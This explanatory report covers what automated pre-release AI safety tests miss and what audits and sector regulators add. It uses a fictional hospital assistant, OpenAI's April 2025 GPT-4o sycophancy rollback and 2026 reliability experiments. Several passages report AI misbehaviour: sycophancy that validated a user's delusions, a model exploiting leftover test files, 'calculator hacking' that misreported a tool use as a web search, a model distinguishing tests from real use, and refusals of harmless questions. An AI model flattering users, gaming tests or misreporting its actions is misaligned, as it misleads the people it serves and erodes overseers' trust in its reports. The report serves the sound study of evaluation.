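# What automated pre-release safety tests of AI miss, and what audits and sector regulators add

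## What automated release tests, audits and sector reviews are

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually run automated tests on them before release. A program feeds the system a fixed set of inputs, scores the outputs and compares the scores with a limit. The tests are an automated gate if the results determine whether the company releases the system, blocks it or refers it to a person.

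Other checks may accompany automated release tests. In an external audit, an outside body examines a system or an organisation. Institutional oversight comes from standing bodies with authority over the release decision, such as a validation unit, a board committee or a supervisor. Sector review is scrutiny under the law of a particular field, such as medicine, road traffic, banking or hiring. These checks examine different things, and people easily mistake a good result from one for evidence that only another could provide.

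### A hospital's patient-message assistant

Suppose a hospital in California buys an AI assistant that drafts replies to the messages patients send through its website. The product is fictional, but hospitals have tried similar ones. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* includes 35 studies of this kind of drafting, published between 2023 and 2025. Most used simulated messages or real ones with identifying details removed. In the live pilots, clinicians rarely used the drafts and edited nearly all of the ones they did use.

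A developer trains the general-purpose language model behind the assistant, tests it and sells access to it. A vendor builds the assistant around that model by writing standing instructions, connecting the patient's record, adding a filter for dangerous content and setting the assistant to send urgent messages straight to a nurse. The hospital links the assistant to its own records and switches it on. A nurse then reads each draft, corrects it and sends it. The nurse is a human reviewer, a person who must approve, correct or answer for a machine's output before it takes effect.

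The hospital therefore runs a deployed system, which includes the model and its instructions, tools, data sources, memory, filters and users. The developer runs its automated release tests before any of these additions exist, and an external auditor may examine the model or the developer at about the same time. The vendor runs its own release tests on the assistant and repeats them at each change. The hospital's AI committee decides whether to buy the assistant. If federal medical device law applies, it applies before sale, while a state law on AI-written messages applies once the assistant is in daily use.

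### What an automated gate consists of

The vendor's gate starts from 400 test cases, each with a made-up patient message, a made-up patient record and a statement of what a good draft must contain. In one case, a patient writes two days after a knee operation that her calf is swollen and sore. The draft must tell her to seek care the same day, and the system must mark the message as urgent. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* lists the points that need particular attention in such drafts: translation, reading level, urgency, treatment instructions and warning symptoms. The gate tests a point such as translation only if the vendor has written test cases for it.

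A grader then gives each draft a verdict. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares three kinds of grader. A program can check that the urgent mark is there. It is cheap and consistent, but tends to reject correct answers in unexpected wording. A second language model can judge clarity or tone against written criteria, but its verdicts vary between runs and need to be calibrated against human verdicts. People give the most trusted judgments, but they are slow and expensive.

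Graders can err in both directions. A false alarm reports a fault that the system or output does not have. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model at first scored 42 percent on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". After researchers fixed the test and made the software around the model less restrictive, the score rose to 95 percent. A false pass clears a system or output that has the fault the check was meant to find. Some of Anthropic's internal tests could have produced this error because Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading files left in the test environment from earlier attempts.

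The gate also needs a threshold. The vendor requires 98 percent of all drafts to pass, including every draft for the 60 urgent messages. Because a model can answer the same message differently each time, the vendor runs every message five times. Passing every run is much harder than passing once. Anthropic calculates that a system that succeeds on 75 percent of single attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42 percent of the time.

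The last part is the decision rule, which blocks the release if any urgent draft fails. If all the urgent drafts pass, the vendor's head of clinical safety decides when the overall score is between 95 and 98 percent, and a lower score blocks the release. *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes similar gates, which use measurable limits to determine whether a version moves forward or is rolled back. It separates these from "governance gates", which cover legal and procedural requirements. The paper presents a design and a plan for testing it, but no results yet.

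A test without a decision rule only provides information. Some of the 16 experts interviewed for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) reported that evaluation results did not always change what companies released. A decision rule can also exist without anyone having written it down as one. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deciding which cases a language model handles alone, points out that any selective system has a threshold, even if it is in a prompt or a business rule.

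Automated tests can be repeated every time a product changes, which no audit or committee can do. Running 400 messages five times each produces 2,000 drafts. A nurse reading one draft a minute would need about 33 hours, and would have to start again whenever the vendor changed a line of the instructions. A program repeats the work quickly and at little cost, and no patient is at risk while it runs. Automated tests are especially good at catching regressions, which are faults in something that used to work. Anthropic recommends a standing set of tests with a pass rate near 100 percent, so that any drop signals a break, and suggests starting with 20 to 50 cases taken from real failures. A mistake that once reached a user then becomes a test that every later version must pass.

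The same guide warns that automated tests can create "false confidence" when they do not match real use. Consistent practices for building them are only beginning to emerge, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in which NIST, the American standards agency, asks for comments on draft guidance by March 2026.

### Auditors, committees and regulators

| Check | Who does it | What they may see | Standard they apply | What they can order |
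|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated gate | The developer or vendor, by program | Test outputs and scores | The company's own thresholds | Release, block, or referral to a person |
| External audit | A body outside the organisation | Whatever a contract or a law opens to them | The organisation's claims, a published standard, or a law | Usually nothing; they report and recommend |
| Institutional oversight | A standing body with authority over the release | Internal documents, local results, incident reports | Internal policy, or a supervisor's rules | Refusal, conditions, withdrawal |
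| Sector review | A public authority for the field | What the law obliges companies to submit or disclose | The law of the field, applied to the intended use | Depending on the law: refusal, recall, fines, action against a licence |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides an auditor's work into verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures the properties of a system or organisation. How much an auditor can verify or evaluate depends on their access to the model's outputs, its weights (the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour), documents and staff. As of December 2025, most outside evaluators of leading models could only send inputs and read outputs, and developers took part voluntarily. Many of the paper's authors work for bodies that carry out or promote such assessments, so they have an interest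 in calling for more of them, although their account of how little evaluators can currently see does not flatter their field.

In the hospital example, an auditor might check the developer's statement that it tested the model for dangerous medical advice. If the auditor found that the statement was false, it could report this, but it could not stop the hospital from using the assistant.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and CHAI, a health AI coalition, published the guidance *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* in September 2025. It recommends that hospitals ask vendors how they tested a tool for its intended use and whether they will validate it on a sample that represents the place where it will run. After launch, it recommends checking tools that inform clinical decisions more often than administrative ones, and giving staff a way to report errors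 to the hospital's leadership and the vendor. The guidance emphasizes local monitoring because outsiders often build the tools and hospitals might not review them consistently.

Since June 2026 the Joint Commission has also offered hospitals a voluntary certification, which is an external audit of the hospital's governance. The programme does not validate or certify individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Joint Commission officials told Healthcare Dive that a hospital needs some register of its AI products and a way to track changes to them, but may choose its own form of governance. This flexibility makes the certificate attainable for a small rural clinic, but it also means that two certified hospitals may examine the same assistant with very different rigour.

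Sector review depends on a product's intended use, meaning the purpose, users and setting for which a company seeks approval. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Congress exempted some clinical software in 2016, subject to four conditions, and the FDA revised its interpretation of them in January 2026, as the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. It is unclear whether the assistant is exempt. The FDA has signalled that some clinical documentation software counts as administrative support, but another law firm, Covington (2026), finds the agency's position on the full range of these tools unclear. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) says its policies still apply to device software intended for patients or caregivers. The same model may therefore face no federal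 review if its vendor presents it as a drafting aid for nurses, but review is more likely if the vendor lets it advise patients directly.

California's AB 3030, in effect since January 1, 2025 according to the law firm BCLP, requires a disclaimer on AI-generated messages about a patient's health, with instructions for reaching a human. The California Legislature (2024) exempted messages that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed, and put violations by physicians under the state's medical boards. Hospitals and clinics risk fines and action against their licences, according to ArentFox Schiff's *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications*. The disclaimer and contact instructions don't make a message more accurate. The nurse is responsible for accuracy, and human reviewers can miss errors. In a simulation that Medical Economics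 reported, all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

### Three questions behind the word "safe"

When a hospital asks whether the assistant is safe, it may mean whether the model behaves well on the tests. The automated release gate measures this, within the limits of its test cases and graders.

The question may instead be whether the deployed system is safe in its setting, and the model's scores are much weaker evidence of that. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) observes that most safety evaluations examine isolated prompts and responses, without the interface or the particular user. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) identifies possible failures in data, software components, output controls and workflow as well as in the model. In the hospital, a sound model will draft a dangerous reply if the connection to the patient's record supplies last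 year's medication list. A system can also fail even when its parts score well. *RADE* gives the example of a component that routes requests between models. It may accurately predict which model people prefer on average and still send the most serious cases to the cheapest one.

A vendor can narrow this gap by running its gate on the complete assistant, and Anthropic insists in its guide that the system under test should work much like the one in use. But the test still uses simulated patients and leaves out the staff who use the assistant, such as a nurse at the end of a shift. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) treats a system inside a workflow, with its policies and human oversight, as a separate level of evaluation for this reason. Hospitals address that level directly when they validate and monitor the assistant locally. Sector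 review also addresses it, for the intended use the company has declared.

External audits are designed to check whether an organisation's claims and decisions deserve trust, provided that the auditor sees documents and staff as well as outputs. A developer can run excellent release tests and then override the results, or publish results for its safest model while supplying a riskier version to particular customers. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the underlying mistake of examining one part correctly and drawing a wrong conclusion about the whole. Internal oversight bodies can do the same check for the organisation's board, but outsiders then have to trust those bodies.

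### Five questions for every case

Suppose the vendor, six months after launch, cuts how much of each record the assistant reads to save money. The new version passes the automated release tests because all 400 made-up records are short. But some of the hospital's patients have long records, and the part the assistant reads no longer includes their medication lists. A hospital pharmacist notices drafts that suggest ibuprofen to patients on blood thinners, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. We can describe what happened by answering five questions, which apply equally well to a release decision, an experiment, an audit or a law.

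1. **What did the check cover?** The assistant's replies to 400 made-up messages with short records.
2. **On what evidence?** Drafts and grades from the test environment, with nothing from the hospital's own records.
3. **Who did the checking?** The vendor, on its own product.
4. **Who found the failure?** A pharmacist, after the release and outside every formal check.
5. **Who could stop or correct the release?** The vendor could restore the earlier version, and the hospital's committee could switch the assistant off. The FDA could step in only if the assistant counted as a device.

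## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday, April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The following Monday the company began withdrawing it because it had made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it sought the user's approval even when that made its answers less true or less useful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. One user reported telling ChatGPT about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), the chatbot replied that it was proud of the user "for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully".

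The update went through OpenAI's usual release checks and was a false pass. Within a week of the rollback, OpenAI described those checks and its decision to launch, so we know an unusual amount about how this happened.

### A new reward for pleasing users

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small changes separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result.

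The fault came from reinforcement learning, a stage of training. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The model's behaviour after training depends on how much weight each signal gets.

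The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had a good reason to use it, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80 percent of the weight, the candid reply has the higher total score, 0.72 to 0.58. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though neither reply's score on the primary signal has changed.

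Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suspects that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this reward proved too easy to exploit. He also cites researcher John Schulman's point that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, as ChatGPT users do when they rate a response.

OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and suspected that other changes had also contributed, including changes to memory, the feature that carries information from one conversation to another. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone, so those tests did not reveal the problem with combining them.

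### Four checks and what they measured

OpenAI lists four kinds of check, in this order:

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether the model feels helpful, respectful and in line with the Model Spec | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
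| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | Good enough for the update to go forward |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, preferences between two answers, usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

Only the safety evaluations were strictly an automated gate, because a bad result could block the launch. They mostly tested how the model responded to people trying to misuse it, and a gushing reply to an ordinary user would not fail such a test. OpenAI also measured deception and hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact), but mainly to track progress.

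The offline evaluations did not test for sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but the company had not made that work part of the release process. An update can make a model both better at coding and more flattering, and a coding test will detect only the change in coding.

The user trial had a subtler weakness, which was that one of its measures was thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model on a reward for those. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the company tried a handful of candidate versions on users, who preferred one that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. Such trials are useful evidence because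 people bring their own questions, so no test author has to guess what they will ask. But a model trained to please will tend to earn more thumbs-up ratings whether or not its answers have improved. To detect flattery, someone would have had to score a sample of the replies for it.

### The testers' objection

Before each launch, experienced model designers at OpenAI test the candidate model by talking to it. The company calls these tests "vibe checks". Some of the designers sensed a problem with the update, but accounts differ on how clearly they described it.

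OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in these sessions and that some testers worried more about changes in tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees told the reporters that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. By their account, the team reached its view after the user trial, when HH was already the favourite.

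Both accounts are imperfect evidence. OpenAI was explaining its own mistake and had some reason to present the fault as hard to see, while the reporters relied on what employees, some of them anonymous, recalled months later. The difference still matters a good deal because, if the testers had named the fault, OpenAI already knew before launch what was wrong with the model and lacked only a score to prove it.

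OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back a model with good results because a few expert testers disliked it. It launched the model because trial users had responded well, and a week later called this the wrong decision. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) described OpenAI's choice to favor the test and trial results over the testers' judgment as the biggest miss of the whole episode.

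Lambert is more sympathetic. He estimates that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to check before a release, and apart from the testers' unease they looked strong. Models often feel slightly strange, and it is hard to work out what is wrong. Researchers also build their careers on improving measurable scores, so they find it natural to trust a measurement over a gut feeling.

The metrics that favoured the update also had commercial value. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure by April 2025. Some people in the field suspected that OpenAI had made the model more flattering on purpose. Lambert rejects this, and adds that the people who train model behaviour at the leading companies are not thinking about user retention. He may well be right about them, but a company that chooses between candidate models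 partly on return visits can end up with the most flattering one even if nobody intends it.

### A weekend in public use

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and users quickly found the fault. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT answered that it had potential. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback for two days after completing the rollout. In response, late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the damage. On Monday, April 28, it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

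OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement after the rollback, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Only OpenAI could decide to release the update to them or withdraw it. Its account mentions no outside approval or board review. Three months later, Georgetown Law was still asking who had authorised the release.

The rollback did not fully solve the problem either. OpenAI restored a version from late March, which it described as giving more balanced responses, and did not go back further because it did not want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the March update among them. The March update had therefore also been a false pass, though a less conspicuous one. A test that compares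 a new version only with its predecessor will miss a fault that both versions share.

The Times also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Nobody can attribute these cases to a version that was live for about four days, and the reporters describe harm over the spring and summer. But the cases do explain why excessive agreement, which can look like a matter of manners, became a safety issue.

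### Would one more test have been enough?

The simplest reading is that OpenAI lacked a test for sycophancy and could add one. Several facts support this. The Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy, and Georgetown Law points to public test sets that anyone could have used. Anthropic, a competitor, had built its own sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI had started work on such tests but had not finished them. Georgetown Law also cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources for safety testing that month. More time on the existing tests would not have helped, since none of them measured sycophancy, but more time might have let staff finish the sycophancy tests.

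OpenAI had a working test for sycophancy by August. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a public safety report on its next main model, OpenAI collected messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a sycophantic reply, then scored each model's answers, with lower scores being better. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in an early user trial by scoring a random sample of replies. GPT-5's replies were sycophantic 69 percent less often than GPT-4o's among free users and 75 percent less often among paying users.

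These improvements are large, but OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in GPT-5's training, so the model had been trained on something close to the test. The trial figures are therefore more convincing than the offline ones, since they come from real conversations. They still depend on OpenAI's definition of sycophancy, and an automatic score may miss more skilful flattery.

A missing test would explain why the numbers looked good in April 2025, but that explanation doesn't help a developer decide what to do about the next fault that nobody has written a test for. OpenAI conceded that its evaluations "won't catch everything". Lambert argues that the company made its training more complicated faster than it extended its tests. Memory makes testing harder still, because the deployed system behaves a little differently for each user, and no set of test personas can cover them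 all.

OpenAI has since tried searching for faults without specifying them first, using a method described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Staff take recent conversations from users who allow this use of their data, strip out identifying details and remove the old model's last reply, and the candidate model writes a new one. Another model then searches the results for new kinds of misbehaviour and counts the known kinds, which gives a forecast that OpenAI can compare with real traffic after launch.

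OpenAI tested this method on about 1.3 million conversations with its GPT-5 models. The search would have caught "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator but presented this as a web search. That was the only significant new misbehaviour the company knew of in ChatGPT over the period. The test was retrospective, so it shows that the method can find one fairly common fault that staff already knew about.

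In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues examined cases where the rate of some forbidden content changed by at least half between versions. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It forecast 10.6 replies per 100,000 that encouraged emotional reliance, and the true figure was 32.1.

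The simulation by Williams and colleagues might not have caught the April update. Sycophancy is not among the 20 behaviours they tracked, so the open-ended search would have had to find it. ChatGPT's flattery was probably common enough for that, since the method struggles only with behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000 and users noticed the flattery almost immediately. But the searching model would also have had to recognise flattery as a fault. This is harder than recognising a clear case of dishonesty, such as pretending to search the web, because excessive warmth is a matter of degree and a single over-warm reply may look acceptable. The simulation also regenerates only one reply per conversation, whereas OpenAI's first statement blamed the April failure partly on ignoring how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time.

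In April 2025, however, OpenAI did not need a new search method to raise the alarm, because its testers had already raised it. The stronger part of the structural reading is that OpenAI gave strong numbers more weight than a weak human signal, and an extra test does not change how such conflicts are resolved.

If any uneasy tester could veto a launch, false alarms might block many good updates. People who check AI output make plenty of mistakes too. This episode is famous because the testers were right, and OpenAI has not said how often they have disliked an update that turned out fine. A more modest rule would treat unease as a reason to investigate. In this case, staff could have read a few hundred replies from the user trial, looking for the eagerness and over-the-top validation that the Model Behavior team had described. That would have delayed the launch by days at most.

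### What OpenAI changed, and testing in 2026

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, including those of personality, deception and reliability, as grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good" (A/B testing compares two versions on users). It also planned to add sycophancy tests to the release process, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not arranged for anyone independent to verify the fixes.

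OpenAI's testing then focused more on vulnerable users. In October 2025 the company reported working with more than 170 mental health experts and achieving a 65 to 80 percent reduction in responses that fell short of its standards. Its newer tests score every reply in long simulated conversations where a model plays a difficult user. They cover mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports improvement in all three over the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

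Emotional reliance overlaps with sycophancy, but a chatbot can praise a terrible business plan without making anyone dependent on it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models that became ChatGPT's new defaults in August 2026, lists no section on sycophancy in its contents. OpenAI may well still test for it internally, but readers of the card get no score to compare with the 2025 results.

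Anthropic publishes more on sycophancy. One of its system cards has a separate section on sycophancy in response to user-supplied prompts. Its main broad test of behaviour uses one model to probe another in simulated scenarios and a third to score what happens. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method by hugobowne, gives totals of about 2,300 sessions per model and roughly 30 scored behaviours. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more prone to "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. It makes sense to score the two together, because a model could pass a sycophancy test by being discouraging about everything. Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use. This has so far had modest effects on its behaviour, but it is some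 reason for caution about any good score.

The August 2026 release also shows how OpenAI now handles conflicting test results. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, which were designed to be difficult, 90.1 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies complied with policy, down from 96.7 percent for the previous default model, so the share of bad replies roughly tripled. But a trial with real users showed no increase in bad replies on self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the disparity.

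OpenAI again gave more weight to a reassuring user trial than to a warning from another check. The decision was easier to defend than the one in April 2025, because OpenAI had looked for the harm itself in the trial rather than relying on whether people enjoyed the conversations. But dangerous conversations about self-harm are rare in ordinary use, so finding no increase in them is weak evidence unless the trial is very large.

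## Two 2026 experiments on what a test score leaves out

Simple arithmetic shows how large a trial must be before a clean result is good evidence about rare harm, and it applies to every automated gate if the tests resemble real use. But two 2026 experiments found that small changes to a test can change a model's answers. Google researchers asked 18 models several slightly different versions of easy questions. Models that nearly always answered a single version correctly were much less likely to get every version right. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, kept the tasks the same and changed only who the user appeared to be, and the models' answers shifted.

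### What a clean result proves

The hospital vendor's gate includes 60 urgent messages, each run five times, which makes 300 drafts. Suppose every draft passes. If the assistant failed 2 percent of the time, and each draft were an independent test, the chance of 300 passes in a row would be 0.98^300, or about 0.2 percent, so we can fairly safely rule out a failure rate that high. With a failure rate of 1 percent, the chance would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so about one such assistant in 20 would get a perfect score.

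Statisticians usually use a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. With no failures in n independent tests, that bound is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so the bound is roughly 3/n. The 300 clean drafts are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as about 1 percent, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. To lower the bound to one failure in 100,000, the vendor would need 300,000 clean tests. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but 300 tests cannot establish that.

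*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also forecasts failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses. It notes that models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold or more in the number of failures they would cause at scale. The forecast depends on what counts as a failure. In that study, 6.1 percent of outputs from the model GPT-OSS were gibberish. The model Gemma produced almost no gibberish but did not refuse in 14.1 percent of cases.

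Very large tests are feasible when a program can generate the questions and check the answers. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) did this on the scale of a million questions, using school-level maths problems built from templates. On one template, a small GPT-OSS model failed about 25 times in 100,000 and a Qwen maths model about 61 times. A test of 300 questions would usually have shown no failures from either model.

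### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models get easy things right every time. Its 544 questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants that might change the names or the layout of a picture. In one question, the model looks at a picture and counts the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it lists the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

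Each model answered every question six times, without tools. The strictest score is the chance that four runs picked from the six on each of a family's four questions, 16 in all, are all correct. A model that gets 23 of its 24 answers in a family right has a single-try score of 96 percent for that family. Its strict score is 33 percent, because on the question with the wrong answer, only a third of the ways to pick four of the six runs avoid it.

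The five best models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries. On the strict measure they averaged 86 percent, ranging from 92.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.5 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the strict measure, partly because it refused some harmless questions. The leading models solved almost every family at least once, so lack of ability explains little of the gap between their single-try and strict scores.

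Misreading pictures accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. Letting a model reason for longer helped much more with text than with images. Going from low to high reasoning effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score by 42 points on maths and symbol tasks, but by only 3 points on vision tasks.

Four people also answered each original question, using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. They were right 91 percent of the time on the questions included in the exam, so a typical person was less accurate than the best models on a single try. Kelly and colleagues attributed all of the human errors to slips rather than unclear questions. But they did not give people the variants or ask them to answer the same questions again, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86 percent. The exam is therefore good evidence that models are inconsistent, but much weaker evidence that they are less reliable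 than people.

### Questions chosen to make models fail

The researchers wrote questions that were easy to explain and easy for a person to solve, and that would make a leading model look absurd if it failed. They kept a question only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They then kept a variant only if at least one of seven models got it wrong. Finally, they dropped families in which two or more of the four people got the original question wrong, and removed 115 more for problems such as ambiguous pictures or inaccurate answers.

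The 14 percent shortfall is not the rate at which models fail on ordinary easy questions. Treating it as that rate would be like judging a city's drivers only at junctions where somebody has already crashed. The failure rate there will be higher than on an average street, and nobody can work out the citywide rate from it without knowing how many junctions had no crashes.

Sixteen of the 18 tested models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, which makes the selection less unfair to them than it may seem. Newer models still fail questions that older ones failed. But the tested models did have some influence on the selection, because the researchers also used their outputs in the final quality checks and in choosing which variant to drop from each family. Unless a variant had a flaw, the researchers dropped a redundant one that models passed most often, which lowers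 scores.

The grading could also affect the result. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 rechecked the ones marked wrong and judged only 3 percent of them possibly right, which suggests that Gemini rarely marked correct answers wrong. The recheck did not cover answers marked right, so it could not detect wrong answers that Gemini had passed.

A vendor looking for weak points could sensibly choose test cases the same way, since most random easy questions would teach it nothing. But it couldn't use the resulting score to forecast how often patients will encounter a failure.

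### Why failures cluster

If a system succeeds on a single try with probability p, and its tries are independent, it succeeds k times in a row with probability p^k. A 98 percent success rate becomes 90 percent over five tries and 72 percent over 16. The exam results make it possible to check this formula against real models:

| Model | Right on one try | Right 16 times out of 16 if failures were independent | Right 16 times out of 16, as measured |
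|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

The formula is far too pessimistic because failures cluster on particular questions. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and half from questions it sometimes got right. For each of the top 12 models, most families with any failure had errors on only one of their four questions. Models from different companies also tended to fail the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, which had 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three questions together had only 11.

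Clustering makes a long run of successes more likely, but it also makes a clean test result less informative. Two assistants could each get 2 percent of drafts wrong, one by failing at random on any message and the other by always failing on the same 2 percent of messages, perhaps those that mention two particular medicines. Running each message five times gives the vendor five chances to catch the first assistant failing on it. For the second assistant, the four extra runs add no information, so the 300 urgent drafts amount to only 60 tests. The upper bound on its failure rate is then about 5 percent instead of 1 percent.

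Repeated runs are still necessary to catch erratic behaviour. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), researchers ran each prompt 100 times for each model and setting. Safety failures occurred in about 5.5 percent of runs even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. With only a few runs per prompt, the estimated failure rate was close to zero. But if a vendor can generate only 2,000 drafts and wants to know how the assistant will handle new messages, it learns more from 2,000 different messages than from 400 messages run five times each.

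### Deploy, block or send to a person

A pass rate from a limited number of runs is uncertain, so a gate that can only pass or fail a system will sometimes decide on too little evidence. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a method for testing AI agents after each change, adds an "inconclusive" verdict. It puts a 95 percent confidence interval around the observed pass rate and compares it with the required rate. The gate deploys the system if the whole interval is above the required rate and blocks the system if the whole interval is below. A person decides if the interval includes the required rate, or if the tests covered too little of the system, for example only a few of its tools.

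Suppose the required pass rate is 85 percent and the agent passes 90 percent of its runs. The interval starts at about 79 percent after 50 runs and about 83 percent after 100, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 runs, it starts just above 85 percent and the gate deploys the agent. Bhardwaj's middle band reflects uncertainty and narrows as evidence accumulates. The hospital vendor also sends middling scores to a person, but its band stays at 95 to 98 percent however many tests it runs.

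Whoever sets up the gate chooses maximum rates for false alarms and false passes. Bhardwaj mostly uses 5 percent for false alarms and 10 percent for false passes. At those rates, the formula for comparing two versions requires about 215 runs of each to detect a fall in the pass rate from 90 to 80 percent. Detecting a fall from 99 to 98 percent, which doubles the number of failures, requires about 2,500.

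False alarms also become more likely as the number of tests grows. If a gate has 50 independent scenarios, each with a 5 percent false alarm rate, a sound system will set off at least one false alarm about 92 percent of the time. *AgentAssay* therefore applies a stricter limit to each scenario.

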